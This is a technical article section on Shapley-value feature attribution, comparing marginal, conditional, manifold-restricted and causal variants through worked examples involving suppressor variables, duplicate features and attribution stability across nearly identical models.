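Frye and colleagues require that models with the same outputs on all real inputs receive the same attributions, which conflicts with the Dummy axiom. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. Since $f$ ignores $x_2$, Dummy requires that $x_2$ receive zero attribution, so by efficiency $x_1$ receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Under $g$, the two attributions are swapped. But $f$ and $g$ agree on every real input, so their attributions should be identical under Frye and colleagues' rule. No method can therefore satisfy Dummy, efficiency and this rule together.

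In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey treat the question of which explanation is correct as usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They ask researchers to report the assumptions behind their attributions.

### Counting the players

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. Using the marginal distribution makes attributions depend on the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs. Using the conditional distribution requires a separate, hard-to-estimate distribution for every coalition of features, and the results depend on which features the analyst includes as players.

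The example at the start shows how large this last effect can be. Add a third feature that is an exact copy of $x_2$, with all three equal to 1. The model still uses only $x_1$. If $x_1$ comes first in the order, it receives 1, and otherwise it receives 0.1, because either of the other features already predicts 0.9. It comes first in a third of the orders, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 0.1 = 0.4,$$

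and each of the unused features receives 0.3. With nine identical unused features, $x_1$ would receive only 0.19. The marginal attributions don't change, since $x_1$ receives 1 however many copies there are. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of one model could therefore reach different numbers, depending on whether the auditors counted a sensitive feature and its perfect stand-in as one player or two.

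Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional attributions violate linearity also rests on a change of players. In their example, a rare input with $x = y = 5$, the feature $y$ receives 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and 0 in the model $x$, but 13.25 in the model $x + y^2$. They count only one feature as a player in each of the separate models, but both in the sum. If both features are players in all three models, $y$ receives 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

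### A compromise and its cost

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to keep the marginal function's treatment of unused features without its impossible inputs. (Blöbaum and Minorics had also written the 2019 defence of the marginal function with Janzing.) Their method, ManifoldShap, requires a region $Z$ that contains the realistic inputs. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

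1. Fix the known features and draw the absent ones from the data without regard to them, as the marginal function does.
2. Discard any combination that falls outside $Z$.
3. Average the model's outputs over the combinations that remain.

The value function is then

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr].$$

The region $Z$ can be wherever the data density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that contains a given share of the data. An analyst can also define it by training a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. The model's behavior outside $Z$ cannot affect the result, and if two models differ by at most some amount inside $Z$, their value functions also differ by at most that amount.

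The restriction brings back some of the credit for unused features. Suppose again that $f = x_1$, now with a correlation of 0.85, and let $Z$ be the smallest region containing 99.9% of the data. When only $x_2 = 2$ is known, nearly all negative values of $x_1$ fall outside $Z$. The remaining values average about 0.8, compared with 0 under the marginal function and 1.7 under the conditional one, so $x_2$ receives about 0.4. If the features are exact yes/no copies, only matching pairs lie in $Z$, and the compromise matches the conditional function.

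Taufiq and colleagues tested this model on 500 inputs in 2023. They then added $5x_2$ to its output everywhere outside $Z$. The table shows how often each method wrongly ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$.

| Method | Original model | Altered outside $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, unrestricted | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |
| Conditional | More than 30% | More than ManifoldShap |

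(For the original model, the unrestricted method gives the marginal attributions. The conditional result agrees with the formula $\arcsin(r)/\pi$, which gives 32%.)

They also built a biased classifier for records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. It used only race for inputs inside $Z$ and two irrelevant columns that correlated with race for inputs outside $Z$. The unrestricted and conditional methods both ranked an irrelevant column first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the classifier was built around the same region that ManifoldShap used. A manipulator who drew the boundary elsewhere could leave some misleading outputs inside the analyst's region.

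A smaller region excludes more unrealistic inputs, but it also moves the results further from the unrestricted attributions and gives more credit to features the model doesn't use.

### Does the purpose decide?

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analysts should use the marginal value function to be "true to the model" and the conditional one to be "true to the data", with neither being right in general. They tried this on a lender's model and on cancer data.

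For the lender, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on the website LendingClub would default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced the top ten one at a time with their average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. As they partly acknowledge, this was bound to happen, because the logarithm of the odds is linear in a logistic regression, so replacing a feature with its average changes the log odds by exactly the size of the marginal attribution.

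The recommendation works well for debugging. Suppose a lender uses the model $f = x_1$, and the system that supplies $x_2$ breaks down and sends only zeros. The scores don't change, so an engineer who sees a marginal attribution of zero for $x_2$ will correctly look elsewhere, while a conditional attribution of 0.45 would lead the engineer to investigate the wrong system. The model's outputs for unrealistic inputs can also matter, because a broken data feed produces records whose values don't fit together, and the lender's model will still score them.

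An auditor who suspects that the same deployed model disadvantages a group through stand-ins may learn more from conditional attributions, as in the census example. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change can't rely on either marginal or conditional attributions. Kumar and colleagues give the model $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is standard normal. A person with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so $x$ receives an attribution of 2. Raising $x$ further would lower the score, although the positive attribution may suggest that it would help. With a single feature, the two value functions are identical, so choosing between them can't solve the problem. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) argues more broadly that popular attribution methods don't reliably serve the purposes people have for them.

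For the study of disease, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, and trained a Lasso model to predict it. When several genes are correlated, Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so the marginal attributions missed many of the 40. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of them.

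Changing the model to Elastic Net, a relative of Lasso that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, worked about as well. The Elastic Net model's marginal attributions also recovered more of the genes. Training it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even an analyst who wants to be true to the data doesn't necessarily need the conditional function.

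It is also unclear what a medical researcher can learn from attributions that are true to the data. Frye and colleagues showed in 2020 that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional value function approaches the probability of the outcome given the known features. The attributions then measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. This helps in choosing a diagnostic test, but finding a treatment requires knowing what would happen if a feature changed.

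The two can have opposite signs. Frye and colleagues describe a case where sicker patients get more intensive treatment, so treatment is associated with death even though it slightly helps patients who are equally ill. With invented numbers, suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and 80% of these get intensive treatment, compared with 20% of the others. Among the severely ill, 40% of treated and 50% of untreated patients die. Among the others, the figures are 5% and 10%. For a severely ill patient who got the treatment, a perfectly accurate model predicts a 40% risk of death, against an average of 25.5%:

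| | Severe illness | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution (percentage points) | +18.5 | −4 |
| Conditional attribution (percentage points) | +11.75 | +2.75 |

The conditional attribution is positive because treatment is a sign of severe illness. The marginal attribution has the right sign for the effect of treatment, but only because the model includes severity and no other variable confounds the comparison. If severity were missing from the data, a model would predict more deaths among treated patients, and both attributions would be positive.

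Freiesleben's dissertation on explainable AI distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it models, and associative explanations from causal ones. Marginal attributions give a causal account of the model, and conditional attributions of an accurate model give an associative account of the phenomenon. Neither is enough for a causal account of the phenomenon, such as a disease. *cc-Shapley*, published in 2026, argues against using conditional attributions for scientific discovery for this reason. It finds that even with two features, considering one in the light of the other can create misleading associations, and that correcting them requires causal knowledge of how the data arose.

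## Can a feature unrelated to the outcome receive a large attribution?

Suppose a model predicts an outcome $z$ from two features, $x_1 = z + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $z$ and the noise $d$ are independent standard normal variables. On its own, $x_2$ gives no information about $z$. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly because subtracting $x_2$ removes the noise.

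Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but be unrelated to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

Take a case with $z = 1$ and $d = -1$, so that $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = -1$ and the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0. The model is linear, so each marginal attribution is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean:

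$$\phi_1 = 1 \times (0 - 0) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = -1 \times (-1 - 0) = 1.$$

The suppressor receives the whole prediction. For the conditional attributions, suppose first that only $x_1$ is known. On average half of $x_1$ is noise, so the expected value of $x_2$ is $x_1/2$, and $v(\{1\}) = x_1 - x_1/2 = 0$. If only $x_2$ is known, the expected value of $x_1$ is $x_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = x_2 - x_2 = 0$. Therefore

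$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 0.5.$$

Learning the value of $x_2$ first never changes the expected output, so all of the attribution to $x_2$ comes from the order in which $x_1$ is already known.

Measures based on accuracy also give the suppressor a positive score. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by 4, and shuffling $x_2$ raises it by 2. Dropping $x_2$ and retraining raises the error from 0 to 0.5.

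### A benchmark with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested how well explanation methods tell suppressors from informative features. The test used generated 8 by 8 pixel images in two classes. A signal that differed between the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and every pixel also contained correlated noise. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left, although the upper right held no information about the class.

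The experiment used 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random signal pixel above a random pixel without signal, so guessing would score 0.5. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the median scores of LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. Permutation importance gave the upper right corner much more importance than the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distractor.

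Two simple global methods, Pattern and FIRM, came close to a perfect score. Pattern is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the example above. FIRM measures how much the expected output given one feature varies as that feature changes. The benchmark defined a correct pixel as one associated with the class, and an accurate model's output closely follows the class, so the success of these two methods is unsurprising and less informative than the low scores of the popular methods.

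Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived each method's output for the best linear classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and both kinds of Shapley value all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. So did counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Looking only at the top-ranked features may not exclude the suppressor, because its coefficient can be more than twice the informative feature's.

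Pattern and FIRM gave the suppressor exactly zero, as did plots of the average output among cases with similar values of one feature. But because all three methods score features one at a time, they give nonzero scores to features the model ignores. For example, if the model is $f = x_1$ and the standardised features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance of $x_2$ with the output is 0.9, although the model doesn't use $x_2$.

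### Must an important feature be associated with the outcome?

With their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. An associated feature may still receive no importance, since a model need not use it.

The argument for the requirement is that readers already assume attributions meet it. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes while the disease itself is equally common in both. A diagnostic model will use sex to correct the marker. A clinician who sees a large attribution for sex may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or may dismiss a good model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant.

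One reply is that the model uses the suppressor, so a faithful explanation should report it. If a fault replaces every value of $x_2$ with zero, the model $x_1 - x_2$ outputs $x_1$ and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, twice that of the best model built without $x_2$. An engineer who trusted an attribution of zero would look for the fault in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for instance to remove the others.

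But they also argue that "using a feature" is ambiguous. Changing $x_2$ alone changes the output $x_1 - x_2$, yet across real cases the output equals $z$, which is independent of $x_2$. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute in a hiring model, a large attribution could look like evidence of discrimination even though the model is removing the attribute's influence from $x_1$. Removing $x_2$ from the inputs would make the problem worse, because the best remaining model, $x_1/2$, has a correlation of 0.71 with $x_2$.

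The requirement itself has a problem when features matter only in combination. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and let the outcome be their product. Each feature alone is independent of the outcome, but together they determine it. A rule that assigns no importance to either feature would leave a perfect model's predictions unexplained. The requirement is therefore most useful as a warning to people who want to learn about a disease from a model, and it is a poor test of whether an attribution describes the model correctly. Two recent methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, extend Pattern to non-linear models and satisfy the requirement under stated conditions.

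### Collider bias

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, shows why a suppressor helps. In the example, arrows run from $z$ and $x_2$ to $x_1$, so $x_1$ is a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. Two independent causes of a collider become dependent once the collider's value is known. For example, whenever $x_1 = 0$, $z$ equals $-x_2$. This association is called collider bias.

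*cc-Shapley* gives the invented example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises blood glucose by 40 points, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4 points. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But under the example's formulas, a glucose reading of 130 implies a 97% chance of diabetes if the carbohydrate intake was 30, and only a 1% chance if it was 80, because the larger breakfast can explain the high reading even if the patient doesn't have diabetes. Conditional Shapley values therefore give a high carbohydrate intake a negative attribution, which a careless reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

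An analyst can't tell from the data alone which reading is right, because a feature that really lowered the risk could produce the same attributions. Three variants of the Shapley value therefore require the analyst to supply causal knowledge.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, and uses the conditional value function. This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph, because two features with no known causal order can appear in either order.

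In the suppressor example, $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$, so the only remaining order reveals $x_2$ first. Revealing $x_2$ changes the expected output by 0, and then revealing $x_1$ changes it by 1. The attributions are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the suppressor, $x_2$.

In 2019, Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric Shapley values, which move credit from immediate causes to earlier ones, to a network that predicts income from census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features.

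An analyst can also reverse the order to ask a different question. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which men had a higher admission rate than women (62% versus 38%) only because the two groups tended to apply to different departments. Revealing the department before gender gave gender an attribution of zero. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record, and gender received a nonzero attribution. The choice of order depends on which influences the analyst considers fair, as well as on causal facts.

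Giving up symmetry can make attributions depend on a causal arrow that has no effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second, the data don't change, but the asymmetric values become 0 for the first feature and ½ for the second.

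### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

The formula looks the same as the one for marginal attributions, but here the intervention changes the feature in the world rather than the model's input. Intervening on a feature changes its effects but not its causes. For example, if season influences temperature, setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature, but heating the air doesn't change the season.

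Causal attributions can credit a feature for an indirect effect on the prediction. Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, and two days, one in autumn and one in winter, are both 13°C. Marginal attributions are identical for the two days. Causal attributions give season some credit because season affects temperature, and they differ between the days because 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. If temperature affected season instead, season's causal attribution would be zero, whereas conditional attributions would be the same in either case.

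But causal Shapley values don't remove suppressors. In the example, setting $x_2$ to −1 first also lowers $x_1$ by 1 on average, so the expected output stays at 0. Setting $x_2$ to −1 after $x_1$ has been set to 0 raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5, the same as the conditional attributions. This is reasonable for a method that explains the model's output, since changing the suppressor while holding the other feature fixed changes that output.

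### cc-Shapley

The method that *cc-Shapley* introduced in 2026 explains the outcome itself, not the output of a particular trained model. It treats the feature under study as observed and the other known features, its context, as set by hand. The contribution of feature $j$ in the context $S$ is

$$I_{do(S)}(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid x_j, do(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid do(x_S)],$$

and the attribution is the average of these contributions with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the feature under study by hand as well would go too far. Neither feature in the example causes $z$, so both would receive zero.

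The suppressor $x_2$ contributes zero without any context, because it is independent of $z$. It also contributes zero when someone sets $x_1$ by hand, since $x_1$ then no longer depends on $z$ or $x_2$ and can't link them. The feature $x_1$ contributes $x_1/2 = 0$ without context and $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ when someone sets $x_2$. The attributions are therefore 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. They add up to 0.5 although the outcome is 1, because the method drops the efficiency requirement.

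The paper proves that this works in general. A path between two variables in a causal graph is open if it can carry a statistical association, and a collider blocks a path unless its value, or that of one of its effects, is known. If no open path connects a feature to the outcome, its cc-Shapley value is zero. This is because setting a variable by hand deletes the arrows into it, which can close paths but never open one, so every contribution in the average is zero. If the graph is also faithful, meaning that no associations cancel out exactly, the method has the statistical association property. The product of two signs isn't faithful, and each feature in that example correctly receives half of the outcome.

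The experiments are consistent with the theorem. In 3,000 random linear systems with eight features, the researchers compared one feature's coefficient with and without a second feature as context. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but setting its value by intervention did not. In a simulation where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, the cc-Shapley value for a high index was positive, but the conditional Shapley value was negative because the model's inputs also included two blood sugar readings, each affected by both the index and the disease.

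The test on real data used protein measurements from cells and a causal graph from earlier research to predict the level of a protein called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Its conditional attributions were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the correct attributions are unknown. The test cases also came from a model fitted to the assumed graph, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors in the graph.

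### When the graph is wrong or unknown

Suppose the analyst reverses the arrow between the two features in the suppressor example and believes that $x_1$ causes $x_2$. With an added arrow from $z$ to $x_2$, this graph can reproduce the data exactly, so no amount of data of this kind would expose the mistake. The attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ become:

| Method | Correct graph | Reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|
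| Asymmetric Shapley | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Causal Shapley | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |

All three methods now assign the entire attribution to the suppressor. Frye and colleagues warned in 2019 that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and advised analysts to have a domain expert verify any they use.

The methods also differ in how much causal information they require. Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial order of the features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for both methods, explains that causal Shapley values need more. The analyst must sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state for each group whether its members depend on each other because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. cc-Shapley needs a graph that includes the outcome, and it assumes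 that no hidden variable affects several others.

Correlated features often share a hidden cause. For example, if $x_2$ is a second sensor that picks up the same interference as the first, neither sensor causes the other. Asymmetric Shapley values then allow both feature orders and return to 0.5 for each feature, while causal Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for the suppressor, $x_2$.

Software can sometimes infer the causal graph from data. This worked in the experiment with 3,000 linear systems, but the data there met the algorithm's requirements of linear relations and non-normal noise. The suppressor example doesn't meet them because its variables are normally distributed. cc-Shapley also requires a lot of computation, since it fits two models for every feature in every context, and it doesn't suit images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning for a causal graph to describe.

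An analyst with no causal knowledge can put all the features in one group, but must still say why they depend on each other. Olsen points out in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* that, with a single group, causal Shapley values equal marginal Shapley values if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional Shapley values if the features influence one another.

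## How can two models that predict alike receive different attributions?

Models trained on the same data are often about equally accurate but use the features differently. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film about one crime told from four perspectives (*Can we Agree?*, 2023). The Rashomon set contains all the models whose error on the data is below a chosen threshold.

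Equally accurate models can still disagree about individual cases, and then it is no surprise if their attributions differ. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, use a narrower set. It contains only models whose predictions are close to those of a reference model $f^*$:

$$\bigl\{f : \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f^*(X))^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\bigr\}.$$

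(An earlier version of the paper has the title *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*.)

### A family of nearly identical models

Their main example has two features that are noisy copies of one signal, $x_1 = z + e_1$ and $x_2 = z + e_2$. The signal $z$ is standard normal, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent normal noise with a small standard deviation $\delta$. A third feature, $x_3$, has mean zero and is independent of the other two. The outcome is $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. For any number $a$, consider the model

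$$f_a = (1+a)x_1 + (1-a)x_2 + x_3 = y + a(e_1 - e_2).$$

The signal cancels out of the error, so only the noise remains. The root mean square difference between the predictions of $f_a$ and $f_b$ is $\sqrt2\,\delta\,|a-b|$. With $\delta = 0.1$, this difference is 0.14 for $f_0$ and $f_1$, while their predictions have a standard deviation of at least 2.

The marginal attributions are $(1+a)x_1$, $(1-a)x_2$ and $x_3$. They go from $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ when $a = 0$ to $(2x_1, 0, x_3)$ when $a = 1$, however small the noise is. For the conditional attributions, Rozenfeld's formula for linear models applies, with a correlation of $1/(1+\delta^2)$, or about 0.99. At $x_1 = 1.1$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, the results are:

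| | $a = 0$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Marginal attributions | 1.1, 1 and 0.5 | 2.2, 0 and 0.5 |
| Conditional attributions | 1.15, 0.95 and 0.5 | 1.21, 0.99 and 0.5 |

The conditional calculation gives $x_2$ nearly half of what the pair contributes even in $f_1$, which ignores it.

The value of $a$ in a trained model may depend on the penalty used in training. A penalty on squared coefficients favours $a = 0$, because the squared coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to $2 + 2a^2$. Lasso penalises absolute values, which add up to 2 for every $a$ from −1 to 1, so its penalty does not favour any value in that range.

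Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 that analysts report a range instead of a single score. Their measure, model class reliance, is the interval between a feature's lowest and highest importance across the models in the Rashomon set. In the example, a tolerance of 0.14 admits every $a$ from −1 to 1, so the coefficient of $x_1$ can range from 0 to 2. *VAR* (2025) lists several later works that also measure importance across the set.

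### Why conditional attributions are stable

Miroshnikov and colleagues treat an explanation method as a map from models to their attributions. The map is bounded if the attributions of any two models differ by at most a fixed multiple of the root mean square difference between the models' predictions on real data.

They proved that the conditional map is bounded. For Shapley values the multiple is 1, even when the differences for all the features count together:

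$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr].$$

Attributions are linear in the model, so the difference between the attributions of $f$ and $g$ is the attribution of $h = f - g$. Suppose we reveal the features one at a time in a fixed order. Each new feature changes the expected value of $h$ by an amount that can't be predicted from the features already revealed, so the successive changes are uncorrelated. Their variances add up to the variance of $h$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[h(X)^2]$. The Shapley value averages these changes over all orders, and averaging can't increase the sum of the variances.

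In the example, the conditional attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ each change by 0.07 (root mean square) between $f_0$ and $f_1$. Their combined change is 0.10, which is below the limit of 0.14.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a similar test with two logistic regression classifiers that behave almost identically on the data. When the features were perfectly correlated, the two classifiers had nearly equal conditional attributions, but their marginal attributions could differ greatly. The advantage of the conditional method shrank when the classifiers were more likely to give different outputs.

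### Where the marginal map breaks down

Marginal attributions depend on the model's outputs for artificial rows, so closeness on real rows doesn't guarantee similar attributions. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore define a second distance that includes the artificial rows. To create a row, pick a subset $S$ of the features at random, with every subset equally likely. Take the values of the features in $S$ from one real row and the remaining values from another. With $P$ for the distribution of the real data and $d$ features, the new distribution is

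$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq N} P_{X_S} \otimes P_{X_{\bar S}},$$

where the symbol $\otimes$ means that the two parts are independent. The result is an intact real row only if $S$ is empty or contains every feature. This happens a quarter of the time with three features, and about once in 524,000 times with twenty.

The marginal map is also bounded when the distance between models is measured over this distribution. With three features, any feature's marginal Shapley value changes by at most about 2.1 times that distance. The distance between $f_0$ and $f_1$ is 1.01, compared with 0.14 on real data, and the marginal attribution to $x_1$ changes by about 1. Marginal attributions are therefore stable when the models agree on the artificial rows as well as on real data.

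The marginal map can be ill-defined on real data alone, because two models that agree on every real row can receive different attributions. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are yes/no features that always match, and each value is equally common. One model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 for every real row. To compute $v(\{1\})$ at the input (1, 1), the marginal method fixes $x_1 = 1$ and draws $x_2$ from the data. Half of the rows supply $x_2 = 0$, so $v(\{1\}) = \tfrac12$. The value function is 0 for every other coalition, so the marginal attributions are ¼ for $x_1$ and −¼ for $x_2$. A model that always outputs 0 makes the same predictions on real data, but both of its attributions are 0.

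The marginal value function is well defined over real data exactly when $\tilde P$ gives zero probability to every region that has zero probability under $P$. Otherwise, the Shapley values can still be well defined, but only if the differences cancel in the formula.

Even when the condition holds, some combinations may be much rarer in real data than among the artificial rows. Let $r_S$ be the ratio of a combination's probability under $P_{X_S} \otimes P_{X_{\bar S}}$ to its probability under $P$. In the 2024 version of the paper, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if these ratios have an upper limit, the marginal map is bounded, with a multiple for each feature of at most

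$$1 + 2\max_S \max_x |r_S(x) - 1|.$$

For independent features, every ratio is 1, and so is the multiple. If two evenly split yes/no features agree in 80% of real rows, each mismatched pair of values makes up 10% of those rows but would make up 25% under independence, so the ratio is 2.5 and the multiple is 4. If the features agree in 99% of rows, the ratio is 50 and the multiple is 99. The multiple is only an upper limit, and the actual differences may be much smaller.

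If the ratios have no upper limit, the map can be unbounded, which means that no fixed multiple is large enough for all pairs of models. For Shapley values, this happens when two features $x_i$ and $x_j$ satisfy

$$\sup_{A,B}\ \frac{P(x_i \in A)\,P(x_j \in B)}{P(x_i \in A,\ x_j \in B)}\; P(x_j \in B) = \infty,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are sets of values that occur together with positive probability. The fraction measures how much rarer a combination is in reality than it would be under independence. The last factor reduces the weight of combinations whose values of $x_j$ hardly ever occur, because these values also rarely fill in an absent feature.

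Two normally distributed features meet this condition even if their correlation is weak. If $B$ is a range of $x_j$ around zero and $A$ moves to higher and higher values of $x_i$, values of $x_j$ in $B$ become ever rarer among points with $x_i$ in $A$, but remain just as common overall. The model's output for these combinations then has almost no effect on its predictions for real data and a much larger effect on its attributions.

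The theorem covers all possible models, which Miroshnikov and colleagues acknowledge is a much larger space than any class of trained models, so training may never produce the worst cases. But even a linear model can have very large attributions. They consider, for example, $f = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{\delta}$, where the features are noisy copies as before. With $\delta = 0.01$, its output has a root mean square of 0.14, while its marginal attributions are $10x_1$ and $-10x_2$.

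### Two experiments with trained models

Miroshnikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such differences. They generated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend on the same hidden quantity $z$, uniform between −1 and 1. $x_1$ is $z$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is $\sqrt2 \sin(\pi z/4)$, which is nearly linear over this range, plus a little noise. $x_3$ is independent of both and takes values between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5. The outcome is $3x_2x_3$ plus noise, so the true function does not depend on $x_1$. Its marginal attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and $1.5x_2x_3$ for each of the others.

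The first experiment in the 2021 paper compared two models trained on the same 25,000 rows. Both were boosted trees, made of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. One was built with a standard gradient boosting program (GBM) and the other with XGBoost, with strong penalties on complexity. Their relative errors were 5.8% and 3.8%. The root mean square difference between their predictions was 0.09, which is small compared with a typical prediction of 1.37.

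They then computed marginal Shapley values for 1,000 rows. XGBoost hardly used $x_1$, while the GBM relied on it heavily. The root mean square gaps between the two models' attributions were 0.181 for $x_1$, 0.186 for $x_2$ and 0.051 for $x_3$. The gaps for the two dependent features were about twice the gap between the predictions. The researchers did not compute conditional attributions, but the theorem implies that these could not have differed by more than 0.09.

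Next they treated $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single feature. They knew the two belonged together because they had built the data that way. The gap for the pair was 0.052. The paper gives 0.49 for $x_3$, but this looks like a misprint for 0.049, since Miroshnikov and colleagues describe both gaps as about half the difference between the models. Efficiency also rules out 0.49, because the gaps for the pair and for $x_3$ must together account for the difference in predictions minus its average. The gap for $x_3$ can therefore be at most about 0.052 + 0.09 = 0.14.

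The second experiment used only XGBoost, with the same settings each time. The researchers trained five models on separate datasets of 25,000 rows, with different amounts of noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$. They compared each model with the true function on rows drawn equally from all five noise levels. The table gives root mean square differences from the true function:

| Noise level in training | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
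|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| Attribution to $x_1$ | 0.674 | 0.334 | 0.284 | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Attribution to $x_2$ | 0.682 | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
| Attribution to $x_3$ | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Attribution to $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one feature | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

All five models predict about equally well, but without noise the attribution gaps are ten times the prediction gap. In that case $x_1$ determines $x_2$ exactly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the feature that the true function uses. With more noise, $x_2$ predicts the outcome slightly better than $x_1$, and the model trained with the most noise depends very little on $x_1$, like the true function.

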